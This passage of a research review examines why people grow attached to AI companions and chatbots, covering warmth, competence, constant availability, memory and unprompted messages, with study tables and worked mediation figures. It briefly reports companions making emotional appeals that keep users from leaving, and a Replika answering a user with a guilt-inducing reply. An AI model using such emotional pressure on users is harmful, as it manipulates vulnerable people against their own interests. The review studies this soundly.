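Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. They then rated three statements about feeling heard, such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and five about the chatbot's performance, including whether it kept track of context.

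| | Companion | Plain assistant | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 492 | 441 | 448 |
| Loneliness before | 36.3 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Loneliness after | 27.5 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
| Fall in loneliness | 8.73 | 2.10 | −0.51 (not significant) |
| Feeling heard | 70.6 | 24.9 | 11.5 |
| Performance | 82.3 | 68.9 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as the plain assistant did. In a follow-up, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after the conversation, and the companion's users again scored lower than the restricted chatbot's users (25.6 compared with 36.9). The result therefore doesn't depend on making people think about loneliness beforehand.

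The companion and the plain assistant used the same model, so greater ability can't explain the companion's advantage. Participants still rated the companion's performance 13 points higher. A caring manner apparently made the model seem better at conversation, although it didn't change helpfulness ratings in the UK trials. The performance scale covered how well the chatbot managed a conversation, so someone could give Jessie the top score without having received any practical help.

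The comparison between the two plain chatbots is more informative about competence, because they had the same name ("AI assistant") and a similarly emotionless style, and differed mainly in how much they could help with. The wider range of help reduced loneliness by 2.6 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.031). It also made people feel more heard, by 13 points. Competence may therefore provide a little comfort even without warmth. But the restricted chatbot had to refuse nearly everything a person might want to talk about, so some of the difference may come from annoyance at the refusals.

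The companion's caring manner seems to have mattered much more, since the companion scored 6.6 points higher than the plain assistant. But the companion also had a human name, Jessie, and users waiting for a reply saw "Jessie is writing". Users of the other two chatbots saw "Processing your request, please wait" and a label on every message marking it as AI-generated. Kleinert and colleagues found that an AI label lowered closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Jessie and the plain assistant differed by 1.9 standard deviations in feeling heard, so the label is unlikely to explain most of that gap, even allowing for the difference between closeness and feeling heard. The effect of the name is harder to judge because the experiment never varied it alone.

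### How much feeling heard explains

De Freitas and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the companion's advantage came from feeling heard and how much from performance. The analysis calculates each contribution as

contribution = a × b

Here a is the gap between two chatbots on a rating, such as feeling heard. The other term, b, is the extra fall in loneliness that goes with each extra point on that rating, among people who had the same chatbot and gave the same score on the other rating. Jessie beat the plain assistant by 45.8 points on feeling heard, and each point went with a fall of about 0.133 points in loneliness:

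45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1

Jessie's total advantage over the plain assistant was 6.63 points, so by this estimate feeling heard accounts for nearly all of it.

The preprint seems to have swapped its two figures for performance. It gives a contribution of 2.70 points in the comparison with the plain assistant and 1.16 in the comparison with the restricted chatbot. But the analysis estimates a single b for performance, so the contribution has to be larger where the gap in performance is larger. Jessie led the plain assistant by 13.3 points and the restricted chatbot by 31.1. As printed, the figures would require b to be 0.20 in one comparison and 0.04 in the other. If we exchange them, b is 0.087 in both (1.16/13.3 and 2.70/31.1). The corrected results are:

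| Jessie compared with | Total advantage | Through feeling heard | Through performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 6.63 | 6.08 | 1.16 |
| Restricted chatbot | 9.24 | 7.86 | 2.70 |

The contributions add up to slightly more than the total, so at equal ratings the analysis predicts that Jessie would reduce loneliness slightly less than the other two. Feeling heard contributes about five times as much as performance in the first comparison and three times as much in the second. The correction does not change the ranking, and the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also concludes that both matter, especially feeling heard.

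That ranking partly reflects what the researchers chose to change. Their instructions created a gap of 46 points in feeling heard between the companion and the plain assistant, but only 13 in performance. The effects per point are closer (0.133 for feeling heard and 0.087 for performance), and the margins of error are wide enough that they could be equal. Performance would probably have had a larger share if the plain assistant had garbled every third reply.

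Mediation analysis can also prove only so much, because the chatbot each person used was randomly assigned but feeling heard was not. A participant whose mood improved for some other reason may have rated the chatbot more generously on whether it had put itself in their shoes.

### Comfort that does not last

Reduced loneliness is some evidence that people get comfort from a chatbot, which is part of the safe-haven marker of attachment. It doesn't show that they would seek out the same chatbot when distressed, or miss it if it disappeared.

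The comfort also seems to be brief. In a separate week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, a daily conversation with the companion lowered loneliness by 5.9 points on average. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable because the benefits did not build up across sessions.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment with university students. Those who texted a supportive chatbot reported less negative mood than those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. But only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. One of the researchers suspects that people also need to give support to feel that they matter, and that a chatbot doesn't let them do this. De Freitas objects that the students in the human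 group had met their partner briefly beforehand. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Short-lived relief could still encourage attachment. If a chatbot makes someone less lonely for an evening but the loneliness is back the next day, that person has a reason to return. These studies didn't measure what would distinguish a bond from a habit, such as whether people would accept a different chatbot that was equally kind.

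### Warm replies and deep questions

In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) measured how close people felt to a chatbot, which is nearer to attachment than loneliness is. In their first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. One version was warm and empathetic, one was factual and avoided emotional language, and one kept its default settings. People felt closer to the warm version than to the other two, and found it more empathetic and more human.

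Dolan reports that people felt about as close to the default version, a modern language model with its abilities intact, as to the deliberately impersonal factual version. This counts against competence as a direct cause of closeness, at least over eight minutes. But Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have become more relational over time, so a current default might score closer to the warm version.

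In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from an exercise that helps strangers feel close. It replied in either the warm or the factual style. Warm replies again made people feel closer. Deep questions worked only indirectly:

1. People who received deeper questions disclosed more about themselves.
2. Those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive.
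3. Those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

Only the questions and the style were randomly assigned, so the evidence for the second and third steps is correlational. Someone who already liked the chatbot might have disclosed more for that reason. Still, the UK trial had a similar result, with a warm manner raising perceived understanding about three times as much as emotional topics did. A chatbot will probably gain little from asking about someone's childhood if it responds with a paragraph of facts.

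Telari and colleagues conclude that responsiveness drives the connection. Their experiments support this, but the warm version also seemed more human, which may be partly why people felt close to it. The participants were mostly young adults, and each had only one conversation.

Machines may make people feel heard partly because people expect little of them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with a total of 3,341 people. In some, AI support was more empathetic than people expected, which made it seem more effective. In others, people worried less about being judged by an AI than by a person, which improved their wellbeing. If pleasant surprise accounts for some of the effect, that part should weaken as people come to expect sympathy from every chatbot, though the relief of not being judged might last longer.

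### Relationships that begin with a task

The best argument that competence drives attachment comes from how people meet their AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. Some members described working with ChatGPT long before they felt anything for it. One had spent several months on creative projects, poetry and problem-solving with a chatbot called Mac. Another opened an account out of curiosity, then began to add emoji, thank-yous and terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom.

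Only 16.7% of the posts said how a relationship began:

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Unintentionally, through practical use | 6.6% |
| Unintentionally, in other ways such as entertainment or curiosity | 3.6% |
| Intentionally, for example to find a partner or relieve loneliness | 6.5% |

The relationship began with practical use in about 40% (roughly 100) of the posts that gave an origin. The paper's overview attributes all the unintentional relationships (10.2% of posts) to productivity, but its breakdown supports this for only 6.6% of posts.

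We can't tell from these figures how often practical use leads to attachment, because people who use ChatGPT for practical tasks without becoming attached to it have no reason to join this community. The sample also consists of the posts that members ranked highest, which may favor stories of unplanned love. Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe that members repeatedly say they never looked for an AI companion, and that many try to counter the stereotype of the lonely user. Members may therefore leave out less flattering reasons for their attachment. The researchers used one AI model to classify the posts, and a second model often disagreed with it, so the classification was only moderately reliable.

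Even if the figures were representative, they would not show that competence caused the attachment. If most people first open ChatGPT to get something done, most relationships with it will begin that way, whatever makes people fond of it later.

Competence may not only attract people to a chatbot but also help them feel heard, because practical requests often contain personal ones. Someone who wants help with an email to an estranged sister has to explain the quarrel, and the chatbot can then respond to the quarrel as well as the email. Each useful answer also gives the person a reason to return and another chance to feel heard.

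A capable model can also play a character that the user has invented. Members of the community write instructions describing their companion's personality, and correct replies that sound too sterile. A model that follows instructions poorly could not keep up the character. Competence would here strengthen human-like cues that come from the user instead of the developer. This might help explain why posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems (36.7%) far more often than with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%). But Replika's users have a large forum of their own, so the shares are a poor guide to which product more people become attached to.

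People also use chatbots for purposes other than the intended ones. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant, so developers of work tools can't assume that people will use them only for work. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders. Participants wanted it to be serviceable, engaging and decent whether they were seeking information or emotional support. The study measured trust rather than attachment, but it suggests that people still want a chatbot to be useful when they turn to it for comfort.

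### When the conversation is too poor

A chatbot can also be too bad at conversation for people to bond with it. In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis asked 118 people, mostly students, to talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a competition for conversational programs, four times. Participants enjoyed meeting it and were impressed by how much it knew, but their interest declined over the following conversations. They found it less attractive as a social partner, felt less intimacy and disclosed less. Their feelings of friendship stayed low throughout.

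In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), the two researchers said that Mitsuku repeated itself, remembered little of earlier chats, and sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate replies. Participants also felt that it lacked humour and empathy. Its knowledge impressed them at first, but didn't make up for these faults.

This is evidence that poor conversation can prevent a bond, but it can't show how much of the failure was due to competence, because bad memory is a lack of continuity and missing empathy is a lack of warmth. Mitsuku also kept reminding people that it was a robot, which Croes and Antheunis thought got in the way of friendship. The study had no second chatbot for comparison, and some of the decline was novelty wearing off. In the UK trial, people's engagement with the warm models fell too, but their separation distress rose over the month.

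The minimum competence needed for attachment is probably fairly low. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas built a caring chatbot on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, and felt better after talking to it for 15 minutes. One researcher's impression is weak evidence, but in the UK trial warmth also raised separation distress, even though the underlying model was far less capable than current assistants. If language models of that generation were already good enough, mainstream chatbots passed the minimum years ago, and further gains in ability may add little attachment. This is consistent with GPT-4o users' rejection of a more capable successor.

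### What competence contributes

To test whether competence directly causes attachment, researchers need to change a chatbot's ability while keeping its manner the same. *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* comes fairly close, with an experiment in which 320 online shoppers used a chatbot that was either warm or cold, and either competent or incompetent. Both warmth and competence strengthened the tie customers felt with the chatbot. Competence but not warmth also made them more accepting of it, and only warmth made the purchase seem less risky.

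This is the clearest experimental sign that competence can contribute to something like a bond. It is still far from attachment, since few people would grieve for a shop's chatbot. Comparing a competent chatbot with an incompetent one also can't show whether greater ability always strengthens the tie, as it may, or people simply dislike chatbots that fail. Telling these apart requires at least three levels of ability (poor, adequate and excellent) with the same persona at each, which none of these experiments included.

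The evidence so far suggests that task competence gives people reasons to try a chatbot and return to it, and that a bond can't form without some minimum of conversational ability. Competence beyond that minimum may also directly increase attachment, but the evidence for this is thin. There is much stronger evidence that feeling heard brings comfort and closeness, although the experiments can't fully separate its effect from that of human-like cues.

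A developer would therefore do little to reduce attachment by switching to a slightly weaker model. The model would have to be so bad at conversation that people gave up on it, and it would then be little use for anything else. Giving it a plainer manner would probably work better. But the plain assistant in the three-chatbot experiment reduced loneliness only about a quarter as much as the companion did, so users who come for comfort would get less of it.

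## Constant access, memory and messages the system starts

In the experiments on competence, every version of a chatbot was equally easy to reach. They therefore can't show how much of an attachment comes from the system simply being there. Availability has several parts, which a developer can change separately:

| Part of availability | Example | How it could build attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Access at any hour | The chat works at 3 a.m. | Users can turn to it in the moment of distress, when friends are asleep |
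| Speed of reply | An answer comes within seconds | Quick relief encourages users to ask again |
| Tolerance of endless use | The tenth question about the same worry gets a patient answer | Users don't have to worry about becoming a burden |
| Continuity | The system asks how yesterday's interview went | Conversations add up to a history with one particular partner |
| Contact begun by the system | A message arrives before the user opens the app | It suggests interest, and brings back users who might have drifted away |

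### What users say about constant access

People who confide in AI often mention how easy it is to reach. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used diaries, chat transcripts and interviews to study 24 people who turned to AI for emotional support at least once a week. All 24 gave convenience as a reason for using it. Most liked the speed, and many liked being able to chat when no person was free. But the study recruited only frequent users, so we don't know whether people with the same access who never confide in AI find it as convenient.

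*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 of them. Users of both products valued human-like qualities, such as emotional resonance and personalised replies, as well as constant availability and endless tolerance, which no human can offer. One ChatGPT user said that nobody could put up with a curious person asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A manager asked ChatGPT when he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he didn't know something. A Replika user whose disability limits her ability to leave home said that the chatbot probably wouldn't reject her or walk away.

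These users describe both constant access and the freedom to ask a chatbot again without feeling that they owe anyone an apology. A telephone helpline may also be open all night, but a caller can still worry about taking up a volunteer's time.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that availability alone is enough for a bond. ChatGPT and Replika are both available at all hours, and users trusted their performance about equally (4.49 for ChatGPT and 4.56 for Replika). But ratings of love for the chatbot averaged 2.44 among ChatGPT users and 6.61 among Replika users. People had chosen their own product, and someone looking for a partner is more likely to pick Replika, so the products may not have caused the whole difference. Still, most ChatGPT users felt little love for it after at least a month of constant access.

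One interview suggests how much the prospect of losing access can hurt, even when the app never stops working. A 50-year-old woman asked her Replika whether unconditional love obliged it to recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then erased the exchange from its memory.

Emotional use can also grow out of practical use. Another of Manoli's interviewees began asking ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in it about the strain. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said she turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her. Another felt more bonded to hers as they spent more time together and it learned more about her. Constant access made these habits possible,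 but the users returned for agreement and the feeling of being known.

### Companions, pets and people

De Freitas argues that AI companions produce unusually strong attachment because they combine availability with reciprocity, apparent empathy, validation and a lack of judgement. He compares them with other things people become attached to. In this version of his table, "yes" means that a feature is typical of the category, at least in part:

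| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person (reciprocal) | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validates feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to judge | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Makes people want to care for it | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

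Companion apps are more available than people, but so are teddy bears and dogs. De Freitas notes that people do become attached to objects, especially when those close to them seem unreliable. But availability alone can't explain attachment to companion apps, because a favourite mug should then inspire an equally strong bond. De Freitas's explanation therefore has to combine availability with other features.

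The table can't show that attachment depends on the combination of features, or how much each one contributes. AI companions have all seven features, and no other category has the other six but lacks availability. Having more of the listed features also doesn't guarantee a stronger attachment. Pets lack only empathy and validation, yet Replika users in one of the studies De Freitas cites expected to mourn a beloved pet more than their companion. The table leaves out that a dog has a body and shares years of daily life with its owner.

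### An instant reply or a human one

Rubin and colleagues, who tested the effect of labelling replies as human or AI, also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a human reply after a wait. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, many chose to wait because they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a fast answer or were curious. Some participants were willing to wait just for a human to read what they had written, even without a reply.

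Nautilus reports that 40% would wait up to two years for a human reply. Few people who needed comfort that evening would accept such a delay, so the figure probably reflects how much they valued human attention rather than how long they could manage without support. The other 60% therefore preferred the AI's immediate answer to a very late human one.

These choices show whom people prefer when both are available. In the middle of the night, a chatbot may be the only one that can answer, so speed could matter more than it did in the study. Speed can also make a system seem less human. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, some participants complained that instant answers felt mechanical. A researcher could test the effect on attachment by sending some users the same replies after a short delay, which the choice experiments don't do.

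### Five weeks of assigned use

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, came closer to testing the effect of regular use. They divided 149 people into two groups, balanced for gender, mental health and previous AI use. For five weeks, 89 people discussed social and emotional matters with an assigned assistant (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi) for at least ten minutes a day. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual.

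| Outcome | Change with assigned use | Change with normal use | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | +60.8% | +27.8% | 33.0 (2.3 to 63.7) |
| Perceived empathy | +34.7% | +8.9% | 25.8 (10.8 to 40.8) |
| Helpfulness | +14.9% | +7.2% | 7.7 (−2.7 to 18.2) |
| Dependence | +9.0% | +9.7% | −0.7 (−11.7 to 10.3) |

The attachment figures sound dramatic because people started low. A move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a 100% increase. Participants' average agreement that they felt attached was 2.58 out of 5, below the midpoint, although 40% of the assigned users agreed by the end. One said of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

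Attachment also meant different things to different people. Of the 45 assigned users whose rating rose, 21 denied having developed an emotional attachment. Some of them may have given a higher rating because they had come to value a useful product. The evidence for the increase is fairly weak, because the margin of error is wide and the researchers compared the groups on 20 outcomes, of which about one would look significant by chance.

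More importantly, the study didn't vary access. People in the normal-use group could open ChatGPT whenever they liked. The assigned users received a daily target, emotional topics, regular reminders and, unless they were assigned Pi, a paid subscription. Any of these could have raised attachment, and in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics alone increased reliance. The assigned users also rated one assistant while the others rated AI in general, and people more easily feel attached to ChatGPT than to a category of software.

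The study therefore suggests that daily emotional conversations can increase attachment, but it doesn't show whether being able to have them at any hour does too. It also can't rule out a rise in dependence, because the interval includes effects of up to about ten percentage points in either direction.

### A chatbot or another student

In the two-week trial that Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues ran with 296 first-semester students, a human peer reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did, even though students could chat with the chatbot, called Sam, at any time. The human partners were unavailable during lectures and sleep.

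*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day. Messages from Sam, the chatbot, showed more empathy and engagement than those of the human partners. Texting a stranger still did more to reduce loneliness, even though the stranger was sometimes busy and Sam was always available.

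The researchers then left the chat rooms open for another week. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that 33% of the human pairs kept chatting, compared with 14% of Sam's users, while 3% of the students assigned to journal kept writing. Voluntary use is a closer measure of attachment than a loneliness score because it shows whether people seek contact when nobody requires it. Most of Sam's users stopped even though it was still available. The human pairs may have continued more often partly because one student could write first and the other might feel obliged to answer.

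Li also said that Sam had a built-in memory and could pick up a subject from days earlier, so a lack of continuity is unlikely to explain the result.

Petrova points out that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Isolated people might respond differently. The two partners also differed in far more than availability, since a fellow student can share experiences, need support in return and invite someone to a party. The comparison shows that an always-available partner can be less effective against loneliness than a fellow student, but not whether limiting Sam's availability would have changed the result.

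### Memory and the feeling of a shared history

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, tested continuity more directly. Its analysis covered 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a language model for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One kept nothing between sessions, one received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

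Participants whose model had conversational memory rated it about two-thirds of a standard deviation more personalised than the control group rated theirs, but they felt no closer to it. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.16 without it and 4.22 with the questionnaire summary. This fits the UK trial, in which memory had mostly null effects on attachment.

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or roughly 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth, whether or not the model had memory. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but like the UK trial, the study had no group with fewer sessions, and the daily questions about closeness may themselves have had an effect. The analysis excluded the roughly 10% of participants who did not finish the study.

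Memory did seem to affect what people told the model. The number of personal details in their messages increased faster when the model remembered earlier conversations, although people did not report disclosing more. This result was exploratory and did not come from one of the main planned tests. If the result holds up, memory could slowly strengthen a bond by leading users to build up a history they would not want to repeat to another chatbot.

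*Not Forgotten* (2026) found that people had a more favourable first impression of a robot when it remembered them. They rated Kim, a humanoid robot head, as more sociable (d = 0.60, or six-tenths of a standard deviation), and in particular as warmer and more trustworthy. When asked which version they preferred overall, 27 people chose the one with memory and 16 chose the one without, a difference that could be due to chance.

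Regular users of companion apps nevertheless value memory highly. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions or virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was pleased when her companion asked whether the jasmine she had been preparing had dried. Another said that a character with memory seemed to have really lived through their stories together.

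The same people had many complaints, which suggest that these systems are better at remembering facts than at judging when to mention them. One companion interrupted a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Another asked its user whether she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after she had felt low. When a user wanted something iced, the companion repeated old advice to avoid cold drinks.

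The DeepMind trial, like the UK one, may have been too short for memory to matter much, whereas some of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed had been using their products for years. Good and bad uses of memory might also cancel out in an average, but that probably doesn't explain the DeepMind result, because participants there found replies with memory just as appropriate as replies without it.

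### Messages the system starts

Some companions contact the user first. One person interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described a companion that sent messages based on the context of their life. Such a message could affect attachment both by reminding the user that the app exists, as any app's notification would, and by suggesting that someone has been thinking about them.

A developer needs to know whether any effect of unprompted messages on attachment comes from the reminder or from the apparent interest in the user. A trial could test this with one chatbot and three groups. The first would get no unprompted messages, the second a plain reminder that the chat is open, and the third a personal message at the same time of day as the reminder. If personal messages produced more attachment than reminders, the apparent interest would matter, and the developer could send only plain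 reminders.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In the interviews, the only hint that users can do without these messages comes from one person, who told Guo and colleagues that they used a companion app every day but had switched the messages off. De Freitas cites a similar experiment, in which emotional appeals kept people in a conversation longer when they tried to leave. However, those appeals were replies to a goodbye rather than messages the system started, and a longer conversation does not necessarily mean a stronger bond.

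### Outages

An outage temporarily removes access without changing the system's character, memory or abilities. It is therefore a better test of availability than an update, which may also change how the companion talks.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that an AI model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Service interruptions, among other events, affected users' sense of control over these relationships. Some users described guilt, grief or distress even though they knew the companion was artificial.

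Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI companion feels mutual when the companion responds in the moment, shares a past with the user and seems like a person. During an outage, only the responses stop. The user still remembers the character and expects it to return, which may be why an outage can feel like someone not answering the phone.

As with other forum studies, we can't tell from this one how common such reactions are, especially because the researchers' search gave extra weight to posts that combined signs of attachment with distress.

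Companies could learn more from a partial outage. If a fault affected only some servers, they could compare the users who lost service with those who didn't, using measures of attachment taken beforehand. If the outage distressed attached users more than equally frequent users with little attachment, that would suggest the reaction was about the relationship and not just irritation at a broken product.

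Unpredictable outages may also make some users check on their companion more often. De Freitas notes that when an attachment figure responds inconsistently, people can become anxious and seek reassurance more intensely. A known closing time should be less unsettling because users can plan around it. Both predictions come from research on human relationships, and no experiment cited here has tested either one on chatbots.

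### Why time spent is a poor measure of availability

Researchers often have data on how much people use a chatbot but not on how available it was. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between how often 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 said they used chatbots and how dependent they said they felt. Differences in use are weak evidence of differences in access here, because all the participants used chatbots at least weekly and general-purpose assistants are open to everyone at any hour.

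The correlation also doesn't show that frequent use made people dependent. Suppose that use has no effect on dependence, but dependence leads people to use the chatbot more:

use = 0.625 × dependence + other influences

If dependence and the other influences each have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, the correlation between use and dependence is:

0.625 / √(0.625² + 1) ≈ 0.53

This example gives the same correlation that Milton and colleagues found, even though cutting use in it would not reduce dependence. The correlation could also be the same if use caused all the dependence. In most real cases, use probably causes some but not all of the dependence. This probably includes the ChatGPT voice trial, where people who talked for longer each day were more dependent but had chosen how long to talk.

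Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness appear to increase each other, but warned that other changes in people's lives could cause both. Existing attachments can also carry over to a new system. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's perceptions of the companion they already had predicted how they saw a chatbot supplied by the researchers. The study linked engagement with the new chatbot to attachment throughout a month, but some of that attachment may have carried over.

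Time spent can also fail to reflect the effect of having access. In Bowlby's account, a person feels secure because the attachment figure is within reach, not because they are constantly in contact. Someone may sleep better knowing that an AI companion would answer at 3 a.m., even if they never open the app, and a usage log would not capture that benefit.

None of these experiments randomised access while keeping the chatbot's style fixed. Chandra and colleagues assigned emotional topics along with chatbot use. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with a person and a journal, and everyone in the memory trials had the same schedule. Kirk and colleagues compared a single session with a month of conversations, but did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

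A direct test would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same chatbot for up to 30 minutes a day. One group could use it at any time, and the other only between 7 and 8 p.m. The researchers would measure comfort-seeking and separation distress in everyone, including people who didn't use all their minutes. If average use were similar but the first group became more attached, the likely cause would be the freedom to choose when to use the chatbot.

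## Differences between users

Most experiments so far report an average across all participants. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models raised separation distress by about six points. The average would be the same if distress had risen by six points in every participant, or by 60 points in one in ten and not at all in the rest. A developer would need to respond very differently in the two cases.

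Differences between users can also make something look like a cause of attachment when it isn't. Someone who badly wants company may be quick both to see a chatbot as a person and to grow attached to it. A survey would then show a correlation between the two, even if giving that user a less human-like chatbot would not weaken the attachment.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied the role of users' own needs. They randomly assigned 183 people, of whom 155 finished, either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness, on social health (roughly, how content people were with their relationships and place in a community), or on how people thought the daily task had affected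 their relationships. However, with about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

On the first day, before anyone knew their task, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. In the chatbot group, those who wanted these more later attributed more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with these attributions (0.03). Wanting company is different from being lonely, since a lonely person may have given up on company and someone with plenty of friends may want more of it.

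People who saw Replika as more human also thought it had affected their social lives more (0.52), mostly for the better. Their scores on the separate social health questionnaire showed no such pattern, so they may have been reporting an impression rather than an actual change.

Guingrich and Graziano combined these results in a mediation analysis. The path from wanting connection to anthropomorphism was 0.54, and the path from anthropomorphism to reported social effects was 0.30. Multiplying them gives 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29.

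As in the three-chatbot experiment, only the task was randomly assigned, not people's wish for company or their belief that Replika has feelings. Participants also rated its human qualities and its social effects in the same surveys. The second path was almost identical in the word-game group (0.31), where people who credited a word game with something like a mind also thought it had affected their relationships more. Seeing Wordle as human is unlikely to change family life, so a general tendency to give strong ratings may explain much of this path in both groups. The first path is more convincing because it was close to zero for the word games (0.08).

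The researchers also explored which of 29 personal characteristics best predicted anthropomorphism. Their more conservative model kept six and explained about 35% of the variation. Five were beliefs or attitudes about AI and robots, and the sixth, the wish for connection, had a very small weight. People's existing views of AI may therefore matter at least as much as their need for connection.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group were asked whether they had carried on. In the Replika group 22% had, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Six people were still using Replika at that point, and 26 were still playing the word game. This is good evidence that most people who are given a companion app don't get hooked on it. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because people can make a habit of a daily puzzle without growing fond of it, and the follow-up didn't ask whether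 they missed Replika. The six people still using Replika are the most likely to have formed a bond, but they are too few to affect the average much.

### Loneliness and attachment anxiety

People who seek out companion apps are a different population. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 666 adults in China, recruited from online communities of companion users. Those who found their AI more human-like reported more problematic dependence, such as failed attempts to cut down and anxiety when they couldn't use it (correlation 0.56).

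Similar questions on the two scales probably inflate this figure, as in the survey by Lan and colleagues. The anthropomorphism scale covered whether the AI understood the user's emotions, and one of the six dependence questions was whether it "really understands me as a person".

The researchers expected people to be more dependent on an AI the more it satisfied their psychological needs (feeling free, capable and connected), and they expected loneliness to strengthen this link. The results from the full sample supported this. The slope linking satisfied needs to dependence was 0.23 among less lonely users and 0.41 among lonelier ones.

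The pattern weakened when they looked at products separately:

| Users | Number | Added effect of loneliness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 666 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.146) |
| Five named companion or character platforms | 583 | 0.057 (−0.007 to 0.121) |
| Other products | 83 | 0.373 (0.192 to 0.553) |

The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis was limited to the five dedicated platforms. Of these, it was clear only on Maoxiang, a Chinese app, and was slightly reversed on Character.AI. Much of the full-sample result therefore came from 83 people using a mixture of other products. The interval for the dedicated platforms still includes the full-sample figure, so loneliness may have a small effect there too. Loneliness by itself was unrelated to dependence after controlling for the other measures (β = 0.016).

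Attachment anxiety is the worry that people close to you will leave or don't care enough. It is a plausible risk factor because anxious people want frequent reassurance, which a companion can provide at any hour without losing patience. In the Chinese survey, it strengthened the link between satisfied needs and dependence by about as much as loneliness did (0.084). But Liu and colleagues don't report this result for each platform, so it could depend on the same 83 people. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2016 experiment by Bartz and colleagues in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Both results suggest considering what people want from others as well as how alone they are.

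### Whether loneliness comes before use

A link between loneliness and companion chatbot use could mean that lonely people turn to chatbots, or that chatbots make people lonelier. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months and found some evidence for both. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more emotional isolation. When they felt less socially connected, they later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

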